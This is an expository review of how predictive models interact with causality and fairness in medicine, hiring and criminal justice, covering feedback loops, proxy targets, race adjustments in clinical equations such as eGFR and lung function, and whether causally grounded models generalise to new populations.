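Of every 100 patients with fast-growing tumours, 20 more now die within six months. The difference in survival between the two groups has doubled, which makes it easier to predict who will survive. The model's AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.71, and a hospital that monitored only AUROC would think the policy was working.

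The formal result covers a simple case. The model uses one yes-or-no feature, the old policy treated either everyone or no one, and the new policy treats only patients whose predicted chance of the outcome is above a threshold. The mix of patients stays the same, and the outcome is not certain in either group. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that the AUROC will stay the same or rise if the outcome is desirable, such as survival, and the treatment does not make it less likely in either group. The new policy is harmful if it withdraws treatment from a group that benefits or gives treatment to a group that it hurts. So if everyone used to receive an effective treatment and the hospital now withholds it from patients with a poor prognosis, using the model can harm those patients even though its AUROC stays the same or rises.

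In the paper's simulations, some harmful policies raised the AUROC by more than 0.1, even when the treatment did not work much better for one group than for the other.

The opposite mistake is also possible. Suppose doctors start giving an effective drug to patients with a high predicted risk of a heart attack. Fewer of those patients have heart attacks, so their outcomes become more like those of low-risk patients and the model's AUROC falls. A hospital might then withdraw a model that was saving lives.

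Checking calibration does not solve the problem. The radiotherapy model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, so it is badly calibrated once their survival falls to 20%. But the heart-attack model also loses its calibration, because its predictions of risk are now too high for the patients it helped. In this setting, a model that is calibrated both before and after deployment has made no difference to patients' outcomes, either because treatment did not change or because it changed only for patients whose outcomes the change did not affect.

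The radiotherapy example is hypothetical, but doctors do use prognosis this way. Van Amsterdam and colleagues cite the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, which is meant to spare patients with a poor prognosis from futile treatment. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021) describes coma patients whose doctors predict a poor outcome and withdraw life support. This causes the patient's death, which hides the mistake if the prediction was wrong.

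These predictions can also keep doctors from noticing that a treatment has improved. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* considers a rule that denies an artificial lung to anyone whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. The technology may improve enough to save some of these patients, but doctors would not find out because no patient below the cutoff would receive it.

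### Fair labels and unfair predictions

Causal diagrams can also show whether a model might create a disparity that is absent from its training labels. Ashurst, Carey and colleagues (2022), in *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions*, measure this by comparing the gap between two groups' average predictions with the gap between their average labels:

**introduced disparity = |gap in predictions| − |gap in labels|.**

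In their example, a model predicts whether job applicants will pass a test. Among men, 80% have degrees in mathematics and 20% in statistics, and among women the proportions are reversed. The pass rate is 51% for mathematicians and 49% for statisticians. Men therefore pass 50.6% of the time and women 49.4%, a gap of 1.2 percentage points.

A model trained to minimise squared error predicts 51% for mathematicians and 49% for statisticians, which reproduces the gap exactly. A model trained to minimise yes-or-no mistakes predicts that every mathematician will pass and every statistician will fail. It therefore predicts a pass for 80% of men and 20% of women, which widens the gap to 60 points and introduces a disparity of 58.8 points.

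Ashurst and colleagues identify the diagrams in which this can happen even if the model is the best possible one for its inputs. At least one input must satisfy two conditions:

1. The diagram connects the input to group membership by a path on which no two arrows point into the same variable. The input can then be correlated with membership.
2. The input can still provide information about the outcome when the model already has all the other inputs. The best model may then need to use it.

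In the hiring example, the degree meets both conditions. If no input meets both, at least one best possible model introduces no disparity. A model with an input that does meet both can introduce a disparity but doesn't have to, as the squared-error model shows. The conditions are easy to meet, so they rule out few real systems.

Squared error does not always prevent the problem. Suppose two groups are the same size and half of the applicants in each would pass a test, so the labels have no gap between groups. The model's only input is whether an applicant has a certificate. In group A, 80% of those who would pass have one, as do 40% of those who would fail. Certificates are harder to get in group B, where 60% of those who would pass and 20% of those who would fail have one. Across both groups, 70% of people with a certificate would pass, compared with 30% of people without one. A model that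 predicts these rates gives an average prediction of 54% for group A and 46% for group B.

Access to certificates, which differs between the groups, is the omitted cause here. Without it, the model has no way to separate ability from access when it uses the certificate. Ashurst and colleagues prove that giving the model group membership as an input removes any incentive to introduce a disparity under squared error and similar losses. In the example, both averages return to 50%. As in Khani and Liang's exam example, however, identical records then get different predictions. Here a certificate holder gets 67% in group A and 75% in group B, and the law may bar an employer from using such predictions.

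### The case against predictive optimisation

Wang and colleagues conclude that some decisions should not rest on predictions of this kind at all. They use the term "predictive optimisation" for systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and then use the prediction to make a decision about that person. They compiled 47 possible examples from 387 articles, reports and web pages, and studied eight consequential ones in detail, including tools for bail, child protection, hiring and lending, as well as the health-cost algorithm from the 2019 study.

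Their causal objection is that a prediction doesn't identify the best response. A child protection tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, can give a family a high score because of abuse or poverty. Money or other practical help could relieve poverty, but the score doesn't show which of the two caused it. A decision can also change the outcome. For example, a court that sets high bail because of a predicted risk of reoffending can raise that risk. And a focus on prediction can keep officials from considering better options. Simple reminders reduce missed court dates, but a system that predicts who will miss one encourages judges to detain people.

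The other six objections include poor targets, unrepresentative data, the limited predictability of people's lives, and the difficulty of contesting a decision. Wang and colleagues found some evidence for all seven objections in all eight systems, but the evidence was partial or circumstantial in more than half of the 56 combinations. They attribute this partly to developers' secrecy and a lack of published research.

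They conclude that people should presume such systems illegitimate until the developers justify them, which stops short of a complete ban. An algorithm that chooses who sees a holiday advertisement needs much less justification than one that helps decide who goes to jail. For a system that can't be justified, they suggest alternatives such as a lottery among qualified applicants, or simple public categories like those American authorities used to allocate scarce COVID-19 vaccines.

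The eight cases give good reason to demand evidence before deployment. They give weaker support for a presumption against the whole category, because Wang and colleagues chose them for their importance and available documentation, not to be representative.

### When a forecast is enough

Some economists reply that many decisions need only a forecast. *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) compares a person deciding whether to carry an umbrella with an official deciding whether to pay for a rain dance. The official needs to know whether dancing causes rain, but the person with the umbrella only needs to know whether it will rain, because carrying an umbrella does not affect the weather.

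They express the difference with a formula. Let D be the decision, Y the outcome and V the payoff. A small change in the decision changes the payoff by

**dV/dD = ∂V/∂D + (∂V/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂D).**

∂V/∂D is the direct value of the decision, such as staying dry. It depends on the outcome, so estimating it requires a forecast. ∂Y/∂D is the effect of the decision on the outcome, which is zero for the umbrella. Estimating this effect requires causal inference.

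Their main example is hip and knee replacement. Recovery takes months, so the operation is futile for a patient who dies soon afterwards. They trained a model on American insurance claims to predict death between 1 and 12 months after surgery. About 4% of all patients died in that period, compared with 24% of patients in the top 10% of predicted risk. Giving those operations to other eligible patients would avoid 10,512 futile operations a year, but it would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have survived.

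Wang and colleagues reply that this problem requires more than forecasting, because patients with the same risk of death may benefit very differently from a new joint. Kleinberg and colleagues had anticipated this objection and checked whether the highest-risk patients had more to gain, using signs such as doctor's visits for joint pain. They found no significant difference. This weakens the objection but does not eliminate it, since those signs measure benefit only indirectly. Wang and colleagues also note that almost four patients would lose an operation for each futile one averted, although they object less to a policy that affects only the riskiest 1%.

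The example suggests a limit to what forecasts can do. If a patient will almost certainly die within months, a forecast is enough to show that a new joint is not worthwhile. Choosing among the patients who will live requires an estimate of how much each would benefit.

A forecast can also be enough when the outcome of one option is already known. A defendant in jail cannot commit crimes outside it, so a judge comparing the crime risk of detention and release only needs to predict what the defendant would do if released. In the pneumonia case, doctors needed to compare two uncertain outcomes and had data on only one. The bail prediction is still difficult because of selective labels, and it leaves out the harm that detention does to the defendant.

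Supporters of prediction also point out that human decision-makers leave things out. The bail study suggests that judges treat irrelevant details as informative. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, 2024) estimates that algorithms in regulation, criminal justice, medicine and education can produce large benefits at no net cost to the government. It recommends more development and careful evaluation, but not necessarily immediate expansion.

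Wang and colleagues accept that human judgement is noisy, costly and biased, but doubt that deployed tools are always better. They cite research in which COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending, was no more accurate than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice. The bail study tested an algorithm that researchers had built, so its success does not show that commercial products perform as well. A court choosing between a tool and its judges needs to compare the two on its own cases.

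### What causal methods assume

Causal methods have to estimate an outcome that nobody observed, and they need assumptions to do so. With ordinary records, analysts usually compare treated and untreated people who have the same inputs:

**E[Y₁ − Y₀ | X] = E[Y | X, treated] − E[Y | X, untreated].**

This equation holds only if no unrecorded cause affects both the treatment and the outcome among people with the same inputs. Suppose doctors send patients to intensive care because they look very ill, and nobody records how they look. Patients in intensive care may then die more often than others with the same records, even if the care saves lives. An omitted cause can therefore mislead a causal analysis as badly as a predictive one. Analysts can calculate how strong an omitted cause must be to change their conclusion, but not whether one exists.

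The records must also contain both treated and untreated people with each set of inputs. The pneumonia data did not meet this requirement for any set of inputs, because every patient was in hospital. Adding intensive care as an input would have let the researchers compare it with an ordinary ward, but not with treatment at home. Finally, the treatment must be roughly the same for everyone, and treating one person must not affect another's outcome, as it could if, for example, one patient took the last bed in intensive care.

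Methods based on a causal diagram depend on the diagram being right. An analyst who leaves out an arrow between group membership and an input may wrongly conclude from Ashurst and colleagues' conditions that a disparity is impossible. A correct diagram of one hospital may not describe the next, so researchers have to test separately whether causal models transfer better to new populations.

A randomised trial avoids the assumption about unrecorded causes, because chance determines who receives the treatment. Cooper and colleagues considered it unethical to send seriously ill pneumonia patients home at random. They suggested instead giving randomly chosen doctors access to the model and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other doctors' patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend the same kind of trial. It measures the effect of the model in practice, where doctors may ignore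 it. But trials take time, and Wang and colleagues note that a lender may have to wait years to learn who repays.

Even a well-run trial can miss a concentrated error if researchers report only the average. Suppose 5% of pneumonia patients have asthma, and using a model causes 19 extra deaths per 100 patients with asthma but prevents 2 deaths per 100 patients without it. Across 10,000 patients, the model causes 95 deaths and prevents 190. The trial would show a clear overall benefit, and only separate results for asthma patients would reveal the harm.

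## Whether adding variables reduces the error

Suppose a hospital uses a model to choose patients for extra care and can add another input, such as each patient's medical spending last year. Researchers who think such systems lack information expect the error to fall, or at worst to stay the same, because a well-trained model can ignore an input that doesn't help. Researchers who blame what the model is trained to predict are less hopeful, because if it predicts cost, last year's spending will improve those predictions but may move them further from patients' need for care.

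Supporters of group-by-group correction would add the input and check whether the errors shrink in each group, which works if the labels used for the check are sound. Advocates of causal reasoning would first ask why the input correlates with the outcome.

### A theorem about extra inputs

Developers often give a model every variable they have, which statisticians call the "kitchen sink" approach. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) prove that this can increase the error when the model's target is a proxy for the outcome of interest.

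Let Y be the outcome that matters, Y′ the proxy, X the inputs the model already has, and Z the input it might gain. The simple model predicts E[Y′ | X] and the full model predicts E[Y′ | X, Z]. Call the difference between the two predictions for a person the shift. With both models judged by their average squared error on the true outcome Y, Theorem 1 comes to

**error of full model − error of simple model = E[shift²] − 2E[shift × Y].**

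The first term is never negative, so changing the predictions adds to the error unless the changes go in the right direction. The second term measures whether they do, and it is large when the new input raises the predictions for people whose true outcome is high.

If the target is the true outcome, the two expectations on the right are equal. The difference is then −E[shift²], so adding the input cannot increase the error. The same is true if the proxy differs from the true outcome only by independent noise. In both cases, the advice to measure more is correct.

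A corollary covers the case where a single new input, Z, has a linear effect on the prediction. Leaving Z out gives better predictions of the true outcome if, among people with the same X, Z is correlated with the proxy and the true outcome in opposite directions, or is not correlated with the true outcome at all.

Adding an input Z can increase the error even when its correlations with the proxy and the true outcome have the same sign. Suppose that, among people with the same X, each unit of Z is associated with an increase of c in the proxy and b in the true outcome, measured on the same scale. Adding Z then changes the average squared error by c(c − 2b) times the variance of Z that remains after accounting for X. If c is positive, the error increases whenever b is less than half of c.

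### Why the sign reverses for neighbourhood

Courts that want to predict crime have data only on arrests, which also depend on how heavily the police patrol an area.

In a hypothetical example, two people from different neighbourhoods were each arrested twice last year. Half of all offences lead to an arrest in one neighbourhood, but only a fifth do in the other. The average person commits six offences a year in both places, and each person's number of offences moves halfway back to that average the next year.

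| | Heavily policed area | Lightly policed area |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests last year | 2 | 2 |
| Offences last year | 4 | 10 |
| Expected offences next year | 5 | 8 |
| Expected arrests next year | 2.5 | 1.6 |

A model that predicts arrests from past arrests alone gives these two people the same score. Adding neighbourhood as an input makes it correctly predict more arrests for the person in the heavily policed area. But a judge who reads the score as a risk of crime will detain that person, who is likely to commit three fewer offences than the other.

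In this case, neighbourhood is unrelated to offending in the population as a whole, but the two are related among people with the same number of arrests. Heavy policing accounts for part of an arrest record, so a person from a heavily policed area needs fewer offences to reach the same number of arrests. Statisticians call a variable with two causes, such as past arrests, a collider. Holding it fixed makes its causes negatively correlated.

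Zanger-Tishler and colleagues found the same pattern in data simulated from a causal model of policing. Leaving out neighbourhood improved predictions of behaviour when neighbourhood had little effect on it, but including neighbourhood was better when the effect was strong enough.

### Tests on felony and health records

The researchers then used 25,918 felony cases from a large American county, covering 2013 to 2019. Both of their models predicted rearrest from a person's age and number of past arrests, and one also used whether the latest arrest took place in a heavily policed district. The rearrests were real. Nobody knows which of these people committed further crimes, so the researchers simulated offending with the formula

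**log-odds of offending = −1 − age/100 + (past arrests)/2 + ρ × (heavily policed district).**

The number ρ describes how the district relates to offending among people of the same age and record. The model without the district ranked the simulated offenders better when ρ was negative, and the model with it ranked them better when ρ was sufficiently positive. A real court would have to decide which value of ρ is plausible, because it cannot learn the value from its arrest records.

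For the second test, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues returned to the health-cost problem. The synthetic records released with the 2019 study include patients' costs and their later health, so a researcher can train a model to predict cost, the proxy, and evaluate it against later health, which is closer to need.

One model predicted cost from all 150 available inputs. The other used 128 measures of current health and left out past costs, age, sex and race. For each model, the researchers counted the patients it would enrol who had at least three chronic diseases the next year. The smaller model found more of these high-need patients at every programme size, and it would also select more Black patients.

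The smaller model omitted both past costs and demographic details, so the test does not separate their effects. Past costs seem the more likely source of the problem, since they directly reflect a patient's access to care and the original commercial algorithm was biased without using race. The result also depends on keeping cost as the target. A hospital that can predict health directly should do that first, and may then find some of the omitted inputs useful.

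### The case for race as an input

Many medical equations use a patient's race to stand in for unrecorded causes, such as pollution, poverty or ancestry. Doctors and economists disagree about whether the equations should include race.

Manski, Mullahy and Venkataramani (2022), in *Using Measures of Race to Make Clinical Predictions*, defend the practice with a general argument about information. Suppose a treatment is worth its costs and side effects for anyone whose risk of a disease is above 10%. Patients with identical records have an average risk of 9%, so a doctor treats none of them. If knowing their race reveals that half have a risk of 5% and the other half 13%, the doctor can treat the higher-risk half without changing the care of the others.

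The average benefit of using race is therefore the share of patients whose treatment changes multiplied by their average gain. It can't be negative, because a doctor who learns nothing useful can go on treating everyone as before. The proof does not require race to cause the disease. It applies to any variable, and Manski and colleagues see no reason to treat race as a special case.

The proof assumes that doctors know the true probabilities and that the predicted outcome is the one that matters. Manski and colleagues explicitly exclude proxies like the one in the health-cost algorithm. Their result is therefore compatible with the kitchen-sink theorem, which covers such proxies.

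Manski and Mullahy also regard race as a temporary substitute that doctors could drop once they have better measures of the things it is linked to, according to The EDU Ledger's *A new paper defends the use of race in medicine*.

### When one group's records are worse

Including race can also help a model account for records that are less reliable for some patients. In *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) studied colorectal cancer in 77,836 adults from the American Southeast. A family history normally signals a higher risk, but patients don't always know their relatives' diagnoses, and doctors don't always ask.

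In the study, 5.9% of Black participants reported a family history, compared with 8.4% of White participants, although Black participants developed the cancer slightly more often. Black participants were also more likely to say they did not know their family history. Among White participants of the same age, those who reported a family history had 74% higher odds of developing the cancer within ten years. Among Black participants, reporting a family history made no measurable difference to the odds.

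A model without race has to give the family-history answer the same weight for everyone. Its risk estimates were too low for Black participants and too high for White ones. Adding race and letting that weight differ by race improved calibration in both groups. Black participants made up 74.4% of the top half of predicted risk under the new model and 66.1% under the old one, so leaving race out could have meant fewer Black patients being offered screening.

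The ranking improved only slightly, with the AUROC for Black participants rising from 0.608 to 0.611. Poor records may not explain the whole difference between the models, since Black participants may have had a higher risk for other reasons, such as less screening. But family history remained a weaker signal when Zink and colleagues added education, income and insurance to the analysis, which makes unequal recording a plausible part of the explanation. Asking every patient more carefully about their relatives would address that part directly.

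### How often race changes a decision

A better estimate helps a patient only if it leads to a different decision. Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*, measured how often that happens for three diseases. They took models that doctors already used, all of which included race, and created versions without it by averaging over race. They counted each intervention for a person with the disease as a benefit of 1 and subtracted the cost of every intervention. The table gives the results per 10,000 people.

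| Disease | People who get the same recommendation either way | Net benefit without race | Extra benefit from race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular disease | 98% | 388 | 2.0 |
| Breast cancer | 97% | 11 | 0.49 |
| Lung cancer | 95% | 158 | 1.76 |

The versions without race were badly calibrated for some groups. For example, they underestimated Black patients' risk of cardiovascular disease and lung cancer. Yet adding race changed few recommendations, and the people affected were close to the threshold, where an intervention's benefits and drawbacks are about equal.

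Race mattered more when treatment was scarce. If only people with a cardiovascular risk above 12% could have statins, using race would add about 80 units of benefit per 10,000 Black patients to the about 533 gained without it. Many people just below such a cutoff would gain from treatment, so mistakes about who is above it lose more benefit.

These calculations assume that the models with race are accurate, which makes race look more useful. The researchers also could not retrain the models without race or give them other inputs that might have compensated. The small gains in the table are therefore fairly strong evidence that race adds little to these ordinary treatment decisions, unless the benefits of treatment differ a lot between groups.

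Using race is also hardest to defend when resources are scarce. *Predictably unequal* distinguishes a patient's own choice about whether to take a statin from a decision about who receives a donor organ. Everyone wants an accurate estimate for the statin choice, but when organs are allocated, a higher or lower score helps one person at another's expense.

### The objection to a coarse stand-in

Critics of race-based equations point out that race groups people with very different bodies and lives. Manski and colleagues quote the economist Andrew Briggs, who argues that race is unlike other inputs because it stands in for many variables, often social ones. *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* recommends examining how each variable contributes to the causal path to the outcome.

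The best-known example is the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), which measures how well the kidneys filter blood. Laboratories usually calculate it from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. An equation published in 1999 raised the result by 21% for Black patients, and a later one raised it by 16%. In *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues (2026) trace this adjustment to what they call a misconception that Black people have more muscle on average.

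The adjustment could delay a transplant. American patients can start accumulating waiting time when their eGFR falls to 20. A Black patient whose result would have been 18 without the factor was given about 21 instead, and had to wait for the disease to get worse.

Even a factor that is correct on average can cause concentrated error. Suppose half of Black patients need an adjustment of 32% and the other half need none. A factor of 16% matches the group's average but is wrong for every patient. At an unadjusted result of 18, the patients who need no adjustment have a true eGFR of 18, but the equation puts them above the cutoff. An audit that compared average errors by race would not detect these errors.

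A racial factor can also make the search for the real cause seem less urgent, because the difference in creatinine looks settled once the equation accounts for it, even though nobody has measured what produces it. Some critics also have a broader social objection, including Jones, who told The EDU Ledger that doctors who use race encourage people to think of it as real.

Adding variables also calls for caution when a model predicts hospital admissions, because admissions depend partly on doctors' decisions. *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* finds that including race may lead to underestimates for some groups. It suggests that race may be better used to check a model for unfairness than to make predictions.

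### What happened after race left the kidney equation

In 2021 a task force of American kidney specialists recommended an equation refitted without race. From July 2022, transplant programmes could no longer use race-based results to list patients. The change had little immediate effect on the number of Black candidates joining the waiting list, which was 6,629 in the first six months, compared with 6,605 before the policy, according to the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which sets the national rules.

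A new equation could not by itself restore the waiting time that patients had already lost. A second policy, in force from January 2023, required transplant programmes to find the Black patients on their lists whom the old equation had delayed and apply to have their time restored. OPTN (2024) reported that, two years after race was removed from the equation, Black patients' chance of receiving a transplant within a year of registration had risen by 3.2 percentage points.

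That comparison cannot separate the two policies from other changes. A national study of 181,314 candidates, published in March 2026, looked specifically at the restored time. HCPLive's *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations Changed Kidney Transplant Access* (2026) gives the results. The 21,119 patients who regained time got back a median of 1.7 years. The start of the policy was associated with an increase of 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 7.0) and no significant change among others. Transplant rates in both groups then declined slowly at about the same pace.

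Not everyone who was owed time received it. At a large transplant centre in Chicago, Obayemi and colleagues found that 109 of 274 eligible patients had gained time. The hospital could find no qualifying laboratory result for another 104, and some patients died or left the list before anyone assessed them. Results from other clinics might have proved a patient's case, but the centre often had no access to them. The policy was meant to correct an omission, but many patients did not benefit because the centre had no qualifying result for them.

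These studies show that removing race and restoring waiting time improved access to transplants, but they do not show whether the new equation is more accurate. Manski and colleagues cite research in which many race-free equations misclassified more patients than equations with race did. The exception was an equation that used cystatin C, a different substance in the blood. Adding race to that equation did not improve its estimates.

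Removing the racial factor may also cause harm. Manski and colleagues report concerns that lower eGFR results could lead doctors to reject more Black kidney donors, reduce chemotherapy doses, or withhold the diabetes drug metformin. Using cystatin C can avoid the choice between a racial factor and a less accurate estimate, but laboratories measure it less often than creatinine.

*From Equation to Equity* (McGovern, 2026) describes hospitals' adoption of the race-free kidney equation as uneven in October 2026. But a growing number of specialties have moved away from race-based tools, according to KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026).

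### Lung function and the meaning of normal

In lung tests, doctors compare how much air a patient can breathe out with what is normal for someone of the same age, sex and height. Older equations for the normal amount also included race, so doctors compared Black patients with other Black people.

If pollution or poverty had damaged the lungs of many apparently healthy Black people, those equations would count the damage as normal. Race would then predict a group's typical lung function but give a misleading standard for health, and the advice to leave out an input that tracks only the proxy would apply.

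In 2023 the American Thoracic Society recommended an equation called GLI Global, which does not use the patient's race. *Pediatric Pulmonology Year in Review 2024* explains that it is a weighted average of the old race-specific equations. If some of the difference between groups is harmless, the average will make healthy Black patients look ill and miss disease in some White patients.

The switch changes diagnoses. *Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation* reports that the switch raised the number of Black patients classified as having restriction, a pattern suggesting reduced lung volume, by nearly 40%. At a safety-net hospital, *Adopting Global Lung Function Initiative Reference Equations Alters Pulmonary Function Testing Interpretation* found fewer normal results among Black patients and more among White and Hispanic patients. These counts alone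 don't show which diagnoses are right.

*Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* (2025) offers better evidence because it followed patients over time. Among Black patients whose results changed from normal to abnormal under the new equation, later lung function followed a path similar to that of Black patients with abnormal results under both equations. White patients whose results changed from abnormal to normal likewise resembled those with normal results under both. This supports the new classifications, although the patients all came from one centre.

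Doctors will also need to know what the new numbers mean. *From Recommendation to Reality* describes a survey in which most clinicians supported the change, but only half correctly answered two questions about how it would alter test results. GLI Global also doesn't cover lung volume or how well gas passes into the blood, and the standards for those still come from European populations.

### What the law allows

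A developer may need data on race to find a model's errors even if the finished model never uses it. European data protection law generally forbids processing data on ethnicity without a specific legal ground, such as explicit consent. The EU's AI Act lets providers of high-risk systems process such data to detect and correct bias when strictly necessary and when other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. They must limit access to the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias, so the exception is better suited to auditing a model than to using the data as a permanent input.

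American rules on using race vary by field. A 2024 federal health rule required hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify clinical tools that use race and to reduce the risk of discrimination, but it did not ban the use of race in those tools. Employers may not adjust job applicants' test scores by race. Lenders may not use race to decide who gets credit, although they may collect it to test their own compliance.

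### Data that would settle a particular case

More variables are likely to help when the target is the quantity that matters, or differs from it only by random error, and there are enough cases to estimate their effects. An input is suspect if it affects how the target is recorded, as policing affects arrests and access to care affects medical bills. The same test applies to race. Including it can improve care if the target is sound and the other records are less reliable for one group. Removing it is better if the target already treats a disadvantage as normal, or if doctors can measure the underlying cause.

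Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest obtaining the true outcome for a subset of people. A sample too small to train a model may still be large enough to compare two models. A hospital could have doctors assess several hundred patients directly, then check whether the model's scores match those assessments better with or without past spending. For the kidney equation, researchers could measure filtration directly and compare the measurements with estimates based on creatinine and race, creatinine without race, and cystatin C. Reporting the results within each racial group, and near the cutoff of 20, would show whose treatment each choice would change.

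If nobody can observe the true outcome, as with undetected crime, developers can simulate it under a range of assumptions. A court might ask criminologists which values of ρ are plausible and check whether adding the district improves the model for all of them. If it improves the model for only some of those values, the court has no basis in its data for claiming that the larger model predicts crime better.

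## Whether models built on causes work better in new populations

A model trained on one population often loses accuracy in another, such as patients at a different hospital or workers in a different state. Some advocates of causal reasoning think developers can limit the loss by predicting an outcome only from its causes. Smoking damages the heart in every city, so a prediction based on smoking should also work in a new city. An appointment with a heart specialist also predicts heart disease, but how well depends on local referral habits. Researchers who want models to have more information would use both inputs.

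### The case for using only causes

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, use a simulation to show when the causal approach works. In a simplified version, the outcome is

Y = X + sR + noise,

where X is a cause, R is an input that predicts the outcome without causing it, and s is the strength of that link. The two inputs are independent of each other, and they and the noise each have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. In the training population s is 1, so a model that uses both inputs predicts X + R, and a model that uses only the cause predicts X. The table gives their average squared errors in new populations.

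| Strength of R's link to the outcome (s) | Error using X only | Error using X and R |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | 2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| −1 (reversed) | 2 | 5 |

The causal model does better only if R's link to the outcome loses more than half its strength or reverses.

Invariant prediction is a way to find inputs whose relation to the outcome will hold in new populations. It assumes that an outcome depends on its direct causes in the same way in every population, unless something interferes with the outcome itself. Researchers collect data from several populations and look for sets of inputs whose relation to the outcome is the same in all of them. The original method, which Peters and colleagues published in 2016, treats an input as a cause if it appears in every such set. A later method, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), trains a network to transform the inputs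 so that the same classifier works best in every training population.

*Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) describes the guarantee behind this approach. If the inputs include all the direct causes, and the new population differs only because something has changed the inputs, the causal model has the smallest possible worst-case error, however large the changes are. Worst-group training protects only against the worst of the groups in its training data. But a hospital does not usually face the worst case, and a model that also uses non-causal inputs can be much more accurate in a population that differs only mildly.

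### What an agent must know to adapt to any change

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove a more general result about agents, meaning any systems that make decisions to maximise a payoff. Suppose an experimenter changes an agent's environment, for example by fixing a variable at one value, and the agent knows what has changed. If the agent achieves the best possible average payoff (zero regret) after every change of this kind and every random mixture of such changes, then its decisions contain enough information to reconstruct the causal diagram, and all the probabilities, for the variables that affect the payoff.

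The proof uses the points where the agent's decision switches. Suppose an agent has to predict whether a patient is ill, without any information about that patient, and scores a point for being right. The experimenter makes the patient ill with probability q and otherwise leaves things alone. If the natural risk of illness is p, the total risk is q + (1 − q)p, and the best prediction switches from "healthy" to "ill" when this passes 50%. A switch at q = 37.5% means that p is 20%. The experimenter can then repeat the test after making everyone smoke and after making everyone stop. If p is 30% when everyone smokes and 10% when no one does, smoking causes the illness.

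Real agents make mistakes, so a second theorem allows for some regret. The reconstructed model is then approximate and may omit weak causal links. When the regret is small, the model's errors grow in proportion to it. A third theorem shows the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to keep regret low.

The theorems need several assumptions:

- The agent's decision must not affect the variables that determine its payoff. This is true of pure prediction but not of a decision to treat a patient.
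- The best decision must depend on the probabilities in the environment, and the payoff rule must be known.
- The changes must cover every relevant variable, including common causes that the agent never observes.
- A few finely balanced environments are exceptions, such as one in which a variable changes the spread of the payoff but never its average.

The theorem gives developers of very adaptable systems a reason to expect those systems to learn about causes, but it does not give hospitals a reason to drop inputs that do not cause the disease. Symptoms are such inputs, yet a causal model of the disease includes them, and an agent could use them for diagnosis while allowing for any change in how they arise. The theorem also concerns agents that can handle all changes, whereas a hospital that adopts a model from another city faces one.

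### A test on 16 datasets

Nastl and Hardt doubted that ordinary data meet the conditions of the worst-case guarantee. They compared models on 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each dataset contained several populations, so they could train a model on some and test it on others. In the diabetes task, for instance, the populations were racial groups.

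They sorted the inputs by hand, using published research and advice from a medical practitioner. The diabetes task illustrates their rules.

| Category | Rule | Examples for diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | The input almost certainly affects the outcome, and the reverse is hard to argue | Education, past smoking, sex, marital status |
| Arguably causal | All causal inputs, plus those with possible effects in both directions and those that plausibly affect the outcome | Obesity, diet, exercise |
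| Anti-causal | The outcome almost certainly affects the input, and the reverse is hard to argue | High blood pressure, heart disease, health insurance |

In all 16 tasks, models with every input were at least as accurate as models with only causal inputs, within the margin of error, in both the training populations and the new ones. In seven tasks, accuracy also fell significantly less in the new populations for the models with every input. It fell less for the causal model in only one task, predicting deaths in hospital, where that model predicted the more common outcome for every patient.

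In all five tasks that had anti-causal inputs, meaning effects of the outcome, adding them to the causal inputs improved accuracy in new populations. Special causal methods such as IRM did no better than ordinary models trained on the arguably causal inputs. Algorithms that search for causes rarely found any. One classified the number of weeks a person worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, though it is more likely a result.

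The gap exists partly because the causal models had little information. For predicting deaths in hospital, Nastl and Hardt counted only 5 of 7,491 inputs as causal, and in seven of the 16 tasks the causal models did little more than predict the most common outcome for everyone. But the broader set of arguably causal inputs contained 1,445 for the hospital task, and models using that set did not beat models using all the inputs in any task either.

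Nastl and Hardt also checked whether misclassifying a few inputs as causal or non-causal could explain the result. They removed causal inputs one at a time, added single inputs to the arguably causal set, and tried 500 random sets of inputs for each task. Almost none of these sets did better than the full set. The exceptions were in a task where models predicted whether students would answer a question correctly, and did better without the input that recorded which skill the question tested. That skill is one of the clearest causes in the study, so the exceptions do not support the claim that models built on causes work better in new populations.

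### What critics say about the sorting

Machlanski and colleagues argue that Nastl and Hardt's study did not really test causal theory. Under that theory, the outcome's relation to its causes should stay the same across populations, but many of the inputs that Nastl and Hardt called causal had some of the least stable relations to the outcome. These included race and place of birth in the income task, and age and difficulty with memory or sight in a task on public health insurance. For many non-causal inputs, the relation barely changed, so a model that used every input had plenty of stable information that the causal model lacked.

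The critics say the inputs may have been unstable because Nastl and Hardt misjudged which ones were causes, or because unrecorded variables distorted the relation between real causes and the outcome. They also point out that a non-causal link can be stable across the populations in a study. For example, a disease may produce the same symptoms in every hospital, but a model that predicts the disease only from its causes would ignore those symptoms.

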